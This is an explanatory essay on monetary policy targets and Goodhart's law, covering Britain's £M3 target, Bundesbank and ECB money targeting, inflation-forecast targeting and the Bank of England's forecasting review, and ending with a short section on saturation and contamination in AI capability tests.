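The government dropped the target gradually over six years. In 1982 it raised the range for that year to 8–12% and applied the same range to M1 and to a very broad measure that included building society deposits. The Bank had wanted an M1 target since the 1970s, but one of Hotson's colleagues there had re-estimated the M1 equations that year and found them "useless for policy", because banks had started to pay interest on current accounts.

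With the higher range, the government finally hit its £M3 target in 1983. At Thatcher's suggestion, officials produced signed charts to mark the occasion, which the Bank's chief economist assumed was a joke.

Lawson became Chancellor that year. In 1984 he dropped the other two aggregates, which were overshooting, and added a target for M0, which consists mostly of notes and coins. In October 1985 he suspended the £M3 target. He brought it back in March 1986 with a much higher range of 11–15%, and £M3 overshot that too. In March 1987 he set no target for broad money.

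This ended published targets only for broad money, though Hotson describes it as the end of published money targets. The government kept a range for M0 into the 1990s, but by then it was guiding policy mainly by the exchange rate. M0 was easier to predict. The Bank's statisticians already had a good equation for banknotes, which they had long used to tell the printing works how many to print. But that equation predicted notes from consumer spending, and a central bank needs to predict spending itself. Cash gives little advance warning of spending because people mostly draw it out when they are about to use it.

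Leigh-Pemberton said in 1987 that dropping the £M3 target had changed little of substance, because the authorities had always been willing to overrule it. That was more or less true after July 1980. He also admitted that the many changes of definition and range had left the public confused.

### Retiring a target that was never meant to predict

Hotson disputes the usual lesson of this story. He argues that the £M3 target never depended on a stable equation and was "a conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies". If he is right, the equation's failure is no argument against the target, because nobody who ran the target was relying on the equation.

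The documents largely support him for the years up to 1979, but less so for 1980, when Howe told the public that controlling the money supply would bring inflation down over a period of years. Needham considers whether ministers were only using £M3 as cover for a squeeze, and concludes that they meant what they said. So the Conservatives took over a target that officials had adopted for discipline and treated it as a guide to inflation.

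Goodhart's law still applies on Hotson's view, but to the link between £M3 and the government's borrowing and interest rates. The target could discipline the government only if keeping £M3 down meant borrowing less or accepting higher interest rates. The corset and overfunding let the government keep £M3 down without doing as much of either. The banks were partly responsible, but the authorities ran both schemes. In 1979 Goodhart warned that another proposed control on money could lead to "comfortable self-deception among the authorities", who would feel free to borrow more as long as the figures looked good.

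An overseer that uses an indicator to forecast should stop relying on it when the forecasts fail. That test doesn't work for the £M3 target, because forecasts based on £M3 had failed before the target began. A better test is whether missing the target still makes the overseer do something unpleasant that it would otherwise put off, and whether that thing still needs doing. In 1977 the answer to both was probably yes. By the end of 1980 a miss no longer led to higher interest rates, and few people doubted that Thatcher wanted to cut government borrowing. The 1980 strategy also included a planned path for borrowing, which was a more direct way to restrain it. The government could have dropped the £M3 target in the 1981 Budget and lost very little discipline.

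The government kept the target because it had staked its reputation on it. Peter Middleton, the Treasury official who had helped design the strategy, saw that the better the government explained why an overshoot didn't matter, the less anyone would believe the next target. Hotson thinks £M3 might have lasted longer if ministers had stuck to Labour's annual targets, because investors were often willing to accept a sensible explanation for a miss.

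The Bank could also hardly tell the public that the target's original purpose was to constrain the Chancellor. People outside the government therefore judged £M3 by how well it predicted inflation, and ministers who wanted to drop it had to explain why it had failed at something officials had not expected it to do.

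## Germany: a money target that lasted because it was not strictly obeyed

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, set a money target every year from 1975 to 1998, even though it missed the target about half the time. Inflation stayed lower in Germany than in most other rich countries. German inflation averaged 4.8% a year from 1974 to 1982, compared with 9% in the United States, according to *Opting Out of the Great Inflation* (Beyer, Gaspar and colleagues, 2013). Otmar Issing, who co-wrote the paper, was the Bundesbank's chief economist in the 1990s and later designed the European Central Bank's approach to money.

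Unlike the Bank of England, the Bundesbank did not take instructions from the government. It adopted the target partly to influence wage bargaining. In 1974 unions and employers had ignored its warnings and agreed on large pay rises, and both inflation and unemployment went up. A published target would show unions and employers how much inflation the Bundesbank was prepared to allow.

### Setting the target

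The Bundesbank started from the identity *MV* = *PY*, written in growth rates:

money growth target = tolerated inflation + growth in potential output − trend change in velocity

For 1996 the Bundesbank tolerated 2% inflation and expected potential output to grow by 2.5%. It also expected velocity to fall by 1%, meaning people would want more money for the same spending. Its target for money growth was therefore 2 + 2.5 − (−1) = 5.5%, and it put a range of 4 to 7% around that.

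*German Monetary Targeting* (1997), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that the Bundesbank used potential output instead of a forecast of actual output because it did not want to stimulate the economy in the short run. This choice also helped keep the target out of arguments about unemployment.

Until 1984 the Bundesbank called the inflation rate it tolerated "unavoidable", because people had already built some price rises into their plans. It always set this rate below current or forecast inflation, and lowered it from 3.5% for 1982 to 2% for 1985. So anyone who read the derivation of the money target could see what inflation rate the Bundesbank was aiming for.

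### From central bank money to M3

Until 1987 the target applied to "central bank money", which was cash plus 16.6% of checking deposits, 12.4% of time deposits and 8.1% of savings deposits. These percentages were the shares that banks had to hold as reserves in January 1974. If someone withdrew 100 marks from a savings account and kept them as cash, central bank money rose by 91.9 marks, even though the person was no richer and might have had no plan to spend the money.

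In 1986 and 1987 interest rates were low and the mark was strong, so people held more notes. Central bank money grew by about 8% each year, well above target, while inflation was close to zero. For 1988 the Bundesbank switched to M3, which gives cash and deposits the same weight. It had not switched in 1981, when central bank money grew too slowly. *German Monetary Targeting* suggests that the Bundesbank worried more about overshoots, because the public might take a run of them as a sign that it had become softer on inflation. But M3 overshot its first target too.

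### Misses and explanations

The Bundesbank said from the start that it would not follow the target strictly, and called its approach "pragmatic monetarism". Leading monetarists replied that the approach didn't deserve the name, as Issing (2024) recalls in *Bundesbank and ECB*. Money growth exceeded the target in each of the first four years. In 1977, for example, the Bundesbank allowed the overshoot because the economy was weak and the mark was rising, and said so in its annual report. When oil prices jumped in 1979, it was much stricter. It raised its discount rate from 3% to 7.5% in little over a year and began to lower the target ranges.

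Beyer and colleagues argue that most misses were deliberate, and that having to justify each one in public disciplined the Bundesbank. It explained its decisions at length in monthly and annual reports. Outsiders could check its account of past events, but they could not check its forecasts because it did not publish them.

The table shows the M3 targets, using the figures that Beyer and colleagues collected.

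| Year | Target for M3 growth, % | Actual, % | Hit? | Inflation, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3–6 | 6.7 | No | 1.2 |
| 1989 | about 5 | 4.7 | Yes | 2.8 |
| 1990 | 4–6 | 5.6 | Yes | 2.7 |
| 1991 | 4–6, cut to 3–5 in July | 5.2 | Yes | 3.6 |
| 1992 | 3.5–5.5 | 9.4 | No | 4.0 |
| 1993 | 4.5–6.5 | 7.4 | No | 3.6 |
| 1994 | 4–6 | 5.7 | Yes | 2.7 |
| 1995 | 4–6 | 2.1 | No | 1.8 |
| 1996 | 4–7 | 8.1 | No | 1.4 |
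| 1997 | 3.5–6.5 | 4.7 | Yes | 1.9 |
| 1998 | 3–6 | 5.5 | Yes | 1.0 |

That makes six hits and five misses, after seven hits and six misses from 1975 to 1987. The count is generous because it treats 1980, 1981 and 1991 as hits. In 1980 and 1981 money grew more slowly than the bottom of the range, and in 1991 M3 was within the original range but above the revised one. If those three years are counted as misses, the Bundesbank hit its target in only 10 of 24 years.

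From 1988 to 1998, inflation averaged about 2.5% in the years when the Bundesbank hit its money target and 2.4% in the years when it missed, so an observer could have learned almost nothing about a year's inflation from whether the bank hit its target that year. The comparison is crude because money is supposed to affect prices only after a year or more.

### Reunification

In July 1990 the mark replaced the East German currency, and M3 jumped by almost 15%. The East German economy was only 7 to 10% as large as the West German one, so this looked like too much money, though *German Monetary Targeting* concludes that huge government transfers to the east absorbed it. East Germans could now buy financial assets that were new to them, and they moved money out of M3 into longer-term assets faster than the Bundesbank expected. Production in the east also fell more than expected. In July 1991 the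 Bundesbank lowered its target range by one percentage point, the only time it changed a range mid-year.

M3 then began to grow faster. Short-term interest rates had risen above long-term rates, so savers preferred time deposits, which counted in M3. Raising interest rates therefore tended to speed up M3 growth, as it had with £M3 in Britain. Subsidised loans for rebuilding the east also kept bank lending high. M3 grew by 9.4% in 1992, almost four percentage points above the top of its target range. Even so, the Bundesbank let interest rates fall from late August, because the mark was rising and the economy was slowing.

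Throughout this period the Bundesbank kept 2% as the tolerated inflation rate in its formula, although it knew it could not bring inflation down that far in time. Long-term interest rates began to fall in early 1991, before inflation had peaked, which suggests that investors believed the Bundesbank would bring it down. Thatcher's government had found that each explanation of a missed target made its next target less believable. The Bundesbank could explain misses with less damage to its credibility because it had a record of low inflation.

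### Did it really target money?

Bernanke and Mihov (1996), in *What Does the Bundesbank Target?*, tried to find out whether the Bundesbank targeted money growth or inflation. The two policies differ when money grows faster than the bank expected but its inflation forecast stays the same because something else offsets the extra money. A bank that targets money would then raise interest rates, while a bank that targets inflation would leave them alone.

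For each month in their data, they used a statistical model to forecast inflation and money growth over the next twelve months. They then tested how these forecasts affected the Lombard rate, one of the rates at which the Bundesbank lent to banks. At a horizon of two years, surprises in the inflation forecast explained 58% of the unpredicted movement in the Lombard rate, and surprises in the money forecast explained 2.5%. The money forecast still helped predict the Lombard rate by more than chance would explain, so the Bundesbank may have paid some attention to money for its own sake. But the effect was small, and they concluded that the Bundesbank mainly targeted inflation.

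The Bundesbank seems to have missed its money target in whichever direction would bring inflation closer to its aim. From 1975 to 1990, for every percentage point that inflation was above that aim, money growth was about 0.9 points lower relative to its target.

However, Bernanke and Mihov used money to forecast inflation in their model and found that it improved the forecast. If faster money growth raised the inflation forecast and the Bundesbank responded, their test counts this as a response to inflation. The Bundesbank may therefore have relied a good deal on money as evidence about future inflation, even though the test can show that money mattered little as a goal.

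Gerberding, Seitz and Worms (2005), in *How the Bundesbank really conducted monetary policy*, objected that most such studies use figures that statisticians have revised for years, whereas the Bundesbank could respond only to what it knew at the time. The three authors, two of whom worked at the Bundesbank, collected the figures as first published, along with the Bundesbank's own early estimates of potential output. Until 1988 those estimates made the economy look weaker than it later turned out to have been.

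Earlier studies had found that a Taylor rule described German policy well and that adding money to the rule explained nothing more. A Taylor rule sets the interest rate according to how far inflation is from its target and output is from its potential. Gerberding and colleagues also got a standard Taylor rule when they used revised data. With the original data, the equation showed no clear response to inflation, which is hard to believe of the Bundesbank. They concluded that the equation was missing something and added two variables: the gap between money growth and its target, and the gap between output growth and potential growth. The equation then showed a response to inflation again, and a clear response to money. The Bundesbank eventually raised interest rates by about half a point for each point of excess money growth, even with inflation and output held constant. It moved gradually,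 so the rise in the first quarter was only about 0.06 points.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Bernanke and Mihov measured how much of the movement in interest rates came from money, while Gerberding and colleagues measured how much rates responded when money was off target. That response can be real and still account for little of the total movement. It also doesn't prove that money was an intermediate target. Gerberding and colleagues suggest that the Bundesbank may have reacted to keep its target credible, but also that money may have held information about inflation further ahead than their equation covered, and that money figures were useful because statisticians hardly revised them. A bank that reacts for the last two reasons is using money as an information variable.

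In another test, Beyer and colleagues replaced money in the interest-rate equation with the things that determine it. They left out unexplained shifts in money demand, reasoning that the Bundesbank would have allowed for them. They found that after 1975 the Bundesbank responded to output growth relative to potential, and took this as a sign of money targeting. Benjamin Friedman, the 1977 critic of money targets, replied in *Comment on "Opting Out of the Great Inflation"* (2013) that the omitted shifts were the only term that could distinguish a money target from an ordinary Taylor rule. When he put them back, the Bundesbank appeared to lower interest rates as money demand rose, the opposite of what a money target implies. Beyer and colleagues then got the expected sign with a different estimate of money demand, but Friedman called their result fragile at best.

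Friedman did find a response to money in the simpler kind of test that Gerberding and colleagues used. But he pointed out that even a real response would not prove that money targets had kept inflation low. The Bundesbank seems to have set policy mainly in response to inflation. Money had some influence on its decisions, and the target gave the bank a regular occasion to explain them.

### Why German money demand stayed steadier

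A target of this kind still works only if velocity is fairly predictable, as it was in Germany. From 1979 to 1998, money grew by just under 6% a year, output by 2.1% and prices by 2.8%, while velocity fell by 1.1% a year. For most of those years the Bundesbank had assumed that velocity would fall by between zero and 1%, so its errors were small on average.

Studies that find stable money demand in hindsight are weaker evidence. Beyer and colleagues cite one for German M3, but they also cite studies that find stable demand for M1 in the United States and Britain over decades that include the breakdowns. Goldfeld's repairs to the American equation had already shown how easy it is to make an equation fit past data.

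The Bundesbank thought it had been fortunate because Germany had freed its financial markets early and neither inflation nor regulation gave banks much reason to invent new accounts. Early deregulation can't be the whole explanation, because Canada also freed its bank interest rates early and still had to give up M1 as a target. Low inflation is a more convincing explanation. In 1981 prices rose by 6.3% in Germany and by about twice as much in Canada, so Germans lost less by leaving money where it was. M3 was also broad enough to include many of the accounts that people might move money into.

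The Bundesbank's light use of its money target better explains why the target lasted than why German money demand stayed steady. When money growth overshot the target in 1986 and 1992, a stricter central bank would have had to either squeeze the economy for no good reason or give up the target. If Goodhart's law were the reason for the steady demand, it would be because the Bundesbank put little pressure on it. But the Federal Reserve was also putting little pressure on M1 when the American money demand equations failed in 1974, and the British equations failed before Britain had a target.

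By the mid-1990s M3 was becoming less reliable. Its growth rose from 2.1% in 1995 to 8.1% in 1996, partly because households were setting aside money to buy shares in Deutsche Telekom. The euro replaced the mark in 1999, so we don't know how much longer the target would have lasted.

### Money at the European Central Bank

Issing joined the new European Central Bank (ECB) in 1998, after arguing in articles for two years that it should adopt a money target. He changed his mind almost at once. The Bundesbank could miss its target, explain why and promise to return to it, because people trusted the bank. The ECB had no track record, and nobody knew how much money people would hold in a new currency. Issing feared that, with a money target, the ECB would have to admit failure soon after it opened.

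Instead the ECB relied on two analyses, which came to be called its two pillars. One drew on many economic indicators and the other examined money, and staff checked the conclusions of each against the other. For the monetary pillar, the ECB announced a "reference value" of 4.5% for M3 growth, which it derived much as the Bundesbank had derived its targets. In *The quantitative reference value for monetary growth* (1998), it assumed inflation below 2%, output growth of 2 to 2.5% and a fall in velocity of 0.5 to 1% a year. Inflation of 1.5% and the midpoints of the other two ranges give exactly 4.5%. The ECB chose a single figure rather than a range because people might have thought it would automatically change interest rates if M3 left the range. Money had therefore become an information variable, though a prominent one.

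Critics said that the ECB paid little attention to money growth and mentioned it mainly to borrow the Bundesbank's reputation. In 2003 the ECB announced that its president would present the economic analysis first, and that the monetary analysis would serve mainly as a cross-check on the longer-term outlook (ECB 2003). It also stopped reviewing the reference value every year. In 2021 it replaced the two pillars with a single assessment (ECB 2025).

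The latest strategy assessment, in June 2025, left this arrangement in place. The ECB's strategy statement (2025) still lists a "monetary and financial analysis" alongside the economic one. But according to the ECB's account of the *Meeting of 25 June 2025* (2025), its decisions since 2023 have rested on the inflation outlook, underlying inflation and how strongly its policy affects the economy, a list that omits money growth. The account also records a complaint that the ECB was too slow to raise interest rates when inflation took off, but it does not mention money growth as a warning the ECB might have missed.

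Issing thinks central banks have gone too far in ignoring money. He accepts that the weak link between money and prices in the 2010s was a good reason to avoid a strict target, but he doesn't think it justified leaving money out of the analysis. He designed the system he is defending, but his claim is modest and close to what Bernanke concluded about the United States in 2006.

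## From money targets to forecasts built on many indicators

The Bundesbank announced targets for money but set interest rates mainly in response to inflation. Other central banks began announcing targets for inflation itself, starting with New Zealand in 1990, Canada in 1991 and Britain in 1992. Inflation is the final goal, so targeting it doesn't rely on a relationship between money and inflation that could break down. But an inflation target gives a central bank little help in deciding what to do today, because a change in interest rates takes a year or two to affect inflation.

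### How three countries came to target inflation

In New Zealand, the Governor could lose their job if inflation left its target band, as Svensson (1996) explains in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*. A narrow band makes it more likely that a Governor is dismissed because of bad luck, such as a jump in oil prices, while a wide one makes it more likely that a Governor who has set policy badly stays on.

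Canada's government had New Zealand's example in mind when it adopted inflation targets in 1991. According to Laidler (2020), in *Interactions among Economic Ideas, Policies and Experience*, the finance department seems to have taken the lead, while the Bank of Canada was unenthusiastic about committing to numerical targets. Inflation was above 5%, and the plan was to lower it to 3% by the end of 1992 and 2% by the end of 1995, give or take a percentage point. It was then supposed to fall to a rate "clearly below 2 per cent" that would count as price stability. But a new government came to power in late 1993, and its finance minister insisted on suspending this last stage. John Crow, the Governor, would not agree and withdrew his candidacy for a second term, so the job went to his deputy, Gordon Thiessen, who accepted the suspension. The 2% target, originally meant as an interim step, is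 still in place.

Britain first tried an exchange-rate target, joining the European exchange rate mechanism in 1990 to tie the pound to other European currencies. *The Science of Monetary Policy* (Chadha, 2015) describes this as giving up on a domestic anchor for prices. Heavy selling of the pound forced it out of the mechanism in September 1992, and the government announced an inflation target the next month. Since 1998, a nine-member Monetary Policy Committee at the Bank of England has been responsible for meeting the target, which is now 2%.

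### The forecast as an intermediate target

Much of this year's inflation follows from wages and prices that people have already agreed on. Svensson puts the delay between a change in interest rates and its effect on inflation at one and a half to two years. A bank that waits to act until inflation leaves its target will therefore act too late. The delay also makes the bank hard to judge, because other things affect prices in the meantime and the bank can always blame them for a miss.

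Svensson proposes that a central bank treat its own inflation forecast as the intermediate target. The forecast looks as far ahead as interest rates take to affect inflation, and the bank raises rates if the forecast is above the inflation target or lowers them if it is below. The Bank of England was already doing roughly this. Mervyn King, its chief economist, had said in 1994 that its intermediate target was expected inflation about two years ahead. The Bank issued Svensson's paper in its working paper series.

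He demonstrated the idea with a small model. Let π be this year's inflation, π\* the target, *i* the interest rate and *y* the output gap, which is how far output is above its potential, in per cent. Without shocks, the simplest version is

next year's inflation = π + α*y*

next year's output gap = β*y* − γ(*i* − π)

Here α is how much inflation rises when output is 1% above potential, β is the share of today's gap that lasts into next year, and γ is how much output falls for each point on the real interest rate, *i* − π. The interest rate affects output after one year and inflation after two, so it is too late to change next year's inflation. Applying the first equation twice gives

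inflation in two years = π + α(1 + β)*y* − αγ(*i* − π)

The bank sets this equal to π\* and solves for the interest rate:

*i* = π + (π − π\*)/(αγ) + (1 + β)*y*/γ

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.6 and γ is 1. Inflation is 4%, the target is 2% and output is 1% above potential. The interest rate should then be 4 + 2/0.5 + 1.6 = 9.6%. Next year, inflation rises to 4.5% whatever the bank does, and output falls to 5% below potential. The year after that, inflation is 2%.

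A 5% output gap is a deep recession. Svensson also considers a bank that cares about output, which he finds should bring the forecast back to target gradually. If the bank wants to close only half of next year's 2.5-point overshoot by the year after, it aims for 3.25% inflation. It then sets the interest rate at 7.1%, and output falls to 2.5% below potential.

Current inflation and the output gap appear in the formula only because they help to predict future inflation. The formula looks like a Taylor rule, but a bank that targets the forecast has to change the numbers in it whenever it learns something new about how the economy works, while a bank that commits itself to a Taylor rule keeps them fixed.

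### How an indicator gains and loses weight

Svensson's full model includes an outside variable that helps predict inflation. Suppose this variable is money growth above its usual rate, and each extra point adds δ points to the two-year inflation forecast. To offset this, the bank must raise the interest rate by δ/(αγ) for each extra point of money growth. If money is growing 5 points above its usual rate and δ is 0.1, the forecast rises by half a point and the bank raises the interest rate by one point, to 10.6%.

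If velocity becomes erratic and the bank's economists cut δ to 0.02, the same money growth adds only 0.2 points to the interest rate. If they cut δ to zero, money growth no longer affects the rate. The bank still promises 2% inflation, so it has no policy to withdraw, whereas Paul Volcker had to hold a press conference to stop following M1, and Gerald Bouey made a speech.

Targeting money growth is a special case of targeting an inflation forecast, in which money growth alone is enough to predict inflation. Svensson thinks the Bundesbank may have been targeting the inflation forecast indirectly.

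The ease of dropping an indicator has drawbacks. When a central bank abandons a public target, it has to explain itself, and people can argue with the explanation. But it can reduce an indicator's weight in a forecast without anyone outside noticing. It can also neglect a useful indicator, as many economists neglected money in 2020.

### Can outsiders trust the forecast?

Svensson calls the inflation forecast an "ideal intermediate target". It uses all the relevant information, so no single indicator should be more closely related to future inflation than the forecast is. The bank can also control the forecast better than it can control inflation itself, and nobody has to wait two years to see it. This assumes that the bank knows the true values of α, β and γ, and that it reports its forecast honestly.

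An outsider who has the same model can use it to check a bank's honesty. Suppose the bank in the example secretly aims for 3% inflation and so sets the interest rate at 7.6% instead of 9.6%. The outsider can put 7.6% into the model, get a forecast of 3%, and ask why the bank is not aiming for 2%. Svensson therefore wanted central banks to publish their models, data and judgements. He thought that a bank should ideally answer for its forecast and not for later shocks. But he would not yet make a Governor's job depend on the forecast, because the bank might misrepresent it.

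Setting policy by outside forecasts would avoid that problem but create another. If forecasters trust the bank to keep inflation at 2%, they will forecast 2% whatever happens in the economy, and the bank will learn nothing from their forecasts. Svensson cites work by the economist Michael Woodford showing that such a policy can make the economy unstable.

A bank's own forecast can look uninformative for a similar reason. In the version of the model where the bank targets only inflation, the two-year forecast is always exactly 2%, so it doesn't correlate with the inflation that follows. Outsiders have to judge the forecast by the size and direction of its errors. Good control can also hide the link between money and spending in this way.

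### How the Bank of England makes its forecast

Woodford, in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, gives the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand as the clearest examples of forecast targeting. Their forecasts come from many models and a good deal of judgement. In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), describes the process in detail.

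The Bank published a three-year forecast every quarter. Work began about six weeks before the committee's meeting, when staff updated the previous forecast with new figures. For the first two quarters they relied on recent data and statistical models, and built up the inflation figure from separate forecasts for many goods and services. For later quarters they used COMPASS, a model of the whole economy with 18 observed variables, and other models for things it left out, such as how interest rates affect different kinds of borrower. Committee members then added their own judgements. For example, they changed the forecast after they came to believe that high inflation was pushing up wages for longer than the models implied.

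The forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected and that the government would do only what it had announced, so it was not quite a prediction. In February 2021 the Bank forecast high unemployment because the government had not yet extended its scheme to pay furloughed workers' wages, although almost everyone expected it to. But the assumption about interest rates let the Bank send investors a signal. If it forecast inflation above 2% in two or three years' time, investors could conclude that the interest rates they expected were too low.

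The Bank also published fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes that widens as the forecast looks further ahead. The committee expected inflation to stay in the darkest, central band about 30% of the time and within the whole fan about 90% of the time. Staff based the width on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those of 2020. Members could widen the fan if they felt unusually uncertain, or tilt it if they thought inflation was more likely to be above the central forecast than below it.

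### The misses of 2021 and 2022

UK inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022. The Bank's mid-2021 forecasts for that date had been more than 8 percentage points lower. Bernanke compared the Bank's errors with those of other forecasters using the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error and so gives more weight to large misses. The table shows this measure, in percentage points, for inflation forecasts made a year ahead.

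| Forecaster | 2015 to 2019 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

The Bank's typical error was about seven times as large in the last period as in the first. Countries faced different shocks, so the ranking doesn't mean much, but everyone did badly. *Forecasting for monetary policy*, a 2025 paper on the Bank's forecasts, also finds that they were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. This is some defence of the Bank's staff, but less of one for relying on forecasts, since a bank that followed either the Bank's forecasts or the benchmarks would have been badly surprised.

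The Bank's errors were also highly correlated with those of outside forecasters, at 0.97. Averaging two equally good forecasts reduces the typical error by about 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by less than 1% if the correlation is 0.97. The outside figure was already an average over a large panel of forecasters, and it still missed by 4.67 points.

Using many indicators doesn't protect a forecast from this kind of error, because the bank feeds them all into the same model. Suppose α in Svensson's model is really 0.25, so inflation responds only half as strongly to output as the bank thinks. The bank sets the interest rate at 9.6% and forecasts 2% inflation, but inflation comes out at 3%, an error that better data on the output gap would not have prevented.

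One such assumption in COMPASS was that people's long-run inflation expectations stay fixed at 2%. This presumes that inflation will return to target, and Bernanke reports that the model tended to forecast too quick a return. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* also suggests that the Bank probably relied too much on stable expectations when it treated the rise in inflation as temporary.

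But the assumption can't explain most of the peak. UK gas prices rose by 520% between the start of 2021 and August 2022, which hardly anyone had foreseen. For the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), staff reran the earlier forecasts with actual energy prices, and this accounted for about half of the peak error. They attribute most of the rest to other global factors, such as the higher price of imported goods. That part of the explanation is weaker. Chart notes in *Central reservations* (2026), a speech by Alan Taylor of the Monetary Policy Committee, show that staff had to add an effect of global prices beyond what the models normally implied. They estimated it afterwards by looking at which prices had gone up.

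After 2022 the Bank's medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low, even though staff now knew about the war in Ukraine and the rise in energy prices. The energy shock therefore can't fully explain these errors, which more likely came from the model or the judgements. Workers may have won larger pay rises to make up for higher prices, raising firms' costs, or the way firms and workers set prices and wages may have changed more lastingly. Bernanke considers a long run of misses in the same direction a particularly strong sign that forecasters should rethink their view of the economy.

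### Bernanke's review and the Bank's response

Bernanke found the most serious problems in the Bank's software and models. Some software was out of date, and staff often had to move results from one model to another by hand. They were so busy producing the next forecast that they had little time to test the models or study old errors. These problems probably didn't cause the large misses, because central banks with other models and software missed by similar amounts. But they made it harder for the Bank to learn from its misses.

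He also criticised the habit of making each forecast by slightly adjusting the last one. Judgements piled up from one quarter to the next, and a judgement that corrects a model's output can also hide errors in the model. The Federal Reserve's staff had faced this problem with their money-demand equation in 1974.

Bernanke made 12 recommendations. He wanted staff to report significant errors and trace their causes, and to replace COMPASS or thoroughly rebuild it. He wanted the Bank to give less prominence to its central forecast and to publish alternative scenarios, which show what would happen if, say, energy prices were higher or the committee chose a different path for interest rates. He also wanted it to drop the fan charts, because members' adjustments to them had little basis in data and the public took little notice of the charts.

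The Bank promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. By January 2026 it had improved how COMPASS handles energy and changed its estimate of how quickly interest rates affect the economy. The published forecast is now a baseline that staff propose and a majority of members consider reasonable, rather than the committee's "best collective judgement".

The Bank of England has also begun to publish a systematic evaluation of its forecasts, along with the code. Staff ask how large the errors were, whether they tended to be in one direction, and whether the forecasters could have done better with information they already had. They compare the forecasts with simple statistical models, with COMPASS run without any judgement, and with a survey of outside forecasters. None of these would have beaten the Bank over the past decade. But the Bank had forecast too much unemployment since 2015,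 and its forecasts for growth, wages and unemployment had not made full use of the available information.

In April 2026 the Bank of England went further than Bernanke had suggested and published no central forecast. War in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict, so its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios instead. In the mildest, according to Reuters (2026), inflation peaks at slightly over 3.5% at the end of 2026 and then falls to slightly below 2%. The committee voted 8 to 1 to keep the Bank's interest rate at 3.75%.

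Using three scenarios makes the uncertainty clear, but Svensson's rule can't be applied to them directly. A committee can set interest rates so that one forecast equals 2%. With three scenarios, it also has to decide how likely each one is, and Taylor points out that scenarios don't come with probabilities. He thinks the process should still be built around a central forecast. He also defends the fan chart, which at least showed how uncertain the forecast was, though he agrees that the Bank sometimes got its centre and tilt wrong.

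Taylor has a different complaint about the central forecast. Investors demand extra return for risk, so market interest rates can be higher than the rates investors expect. When the Bank used these higher rates in its model, they lowered its inflation forecast for the second and third years. A forecast well below 2% would have signalled that interest rates were too high. But the published forecast ended close to 2%, which made sense only if something else, such as a recovery in household spending, pushed inflation back up. The recovery didn't come, and from February 2025 to February 2026 inflation tended to be lower and unemployment higher than forecast.

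Taylor thought the interest rates in these forecasts were too high, so the argument suits his own view of policy. If he is right, this is close to Goodhart's law. The forecast was supposed to show whether policy was on course, and it became less informative because the Bank also used it to send a message, without anyone outside the Bank having to game it. The Bank could remove part of the problem by publishing its own expected path for interest rates, as the central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand do. Bernanke left that decision for later, and Aikman and Barwell (2026), who collected reactions to his review, report that people who follow the Bank closely were still discussing it.

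### The Labour Force Survey

Britain's main measure of unemployment comes from the Labour Force Survey, in which the Office for National Statistics asks households about their work. In October 2023 the office suspended its usual estimates because fewer and fewer households were answering. People had no reason to manipulate the unemployment rate, and the Bank of England had no target for it.

A low response rate makes a survey less precise and can also bias it. If only a quarter as many people answer, the random error in the results doubles. The bias is worse because a larger sample doesn't remove it. Suppose 4% of the people who answer are unemployed, but 6% of those who don't. The survey will show 4% unemployment however many people answer, but the true rate is 4.4% if 80% answer and 5.6% if only 20% do. Statisticians can adjust for age and region, but people who answer may still differ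 from people of the same age and region who don't.

The Bank of England could give the survey less weight without changing its inflation target, whereas a central bank with an unemployment target would have been in serious trouble. The Bank looked at payroll tax records, unemployment benefit claims and employer surveys, and it now makes its short-term labour market forecasts with a statistical model that combines surveys and official data. Payroll records leave out the self-employed, and the number of benefit claimants depends on the eligibility rules. These faults are largely unrelated, so combining the sources helps more than averaging inflation forecasts that all missed the same energy shock.

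Without the survey, the Bank still had less evidence on whether a shortage of workers was one of the possible causes of long-lasting inflation. The survey had also provided the outcomes for scoring the Bank's unemployment forecasts. When Bernanke calculated the forecast errors up to the third quarter of 2023, the survey had no figure for that quarter, so he had to use the Bank's own estimate.

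## AI capability tests that saturate, leak or are replaced

The Labour Force Survey became less useful because too few people answered it, whereas AI capability tests often become less useful because models answer almost everything correctly. A test is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates one model from another or rules anything out. An exam of simple sums is saturated for adults, since a bookkeeper and a mathematics professor would both get full marks. Adding more simple sums wouldn't help tell them apart.

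Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on text from the internet, where people post and discuss tests, so contamination can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. Suppose a model that would otherwise score 60% on a test has seen the answers to a fifth of the questions. If it gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, it scores 68% (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60), and the score alone doesn't show that eight points came from contamination.

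*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats both problems as examples of what Goodhart described. It cites the GPT-4 report, in which OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard tests had accidentally got into the training data. It also argues that AI is worse than earlier cases because models adapt to a test directly, with no person in between. That goes too far, because running a test doesn't change a model. A model adapts when developers train it on the test or on similar tasks, or when they pick the version that scores best.

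### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI put it together when models were already close to full marks on older exams. In the January 2025 paper that introduced it, Long Phan and colleagues reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model had tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but tools can't explain most of a gain that large.

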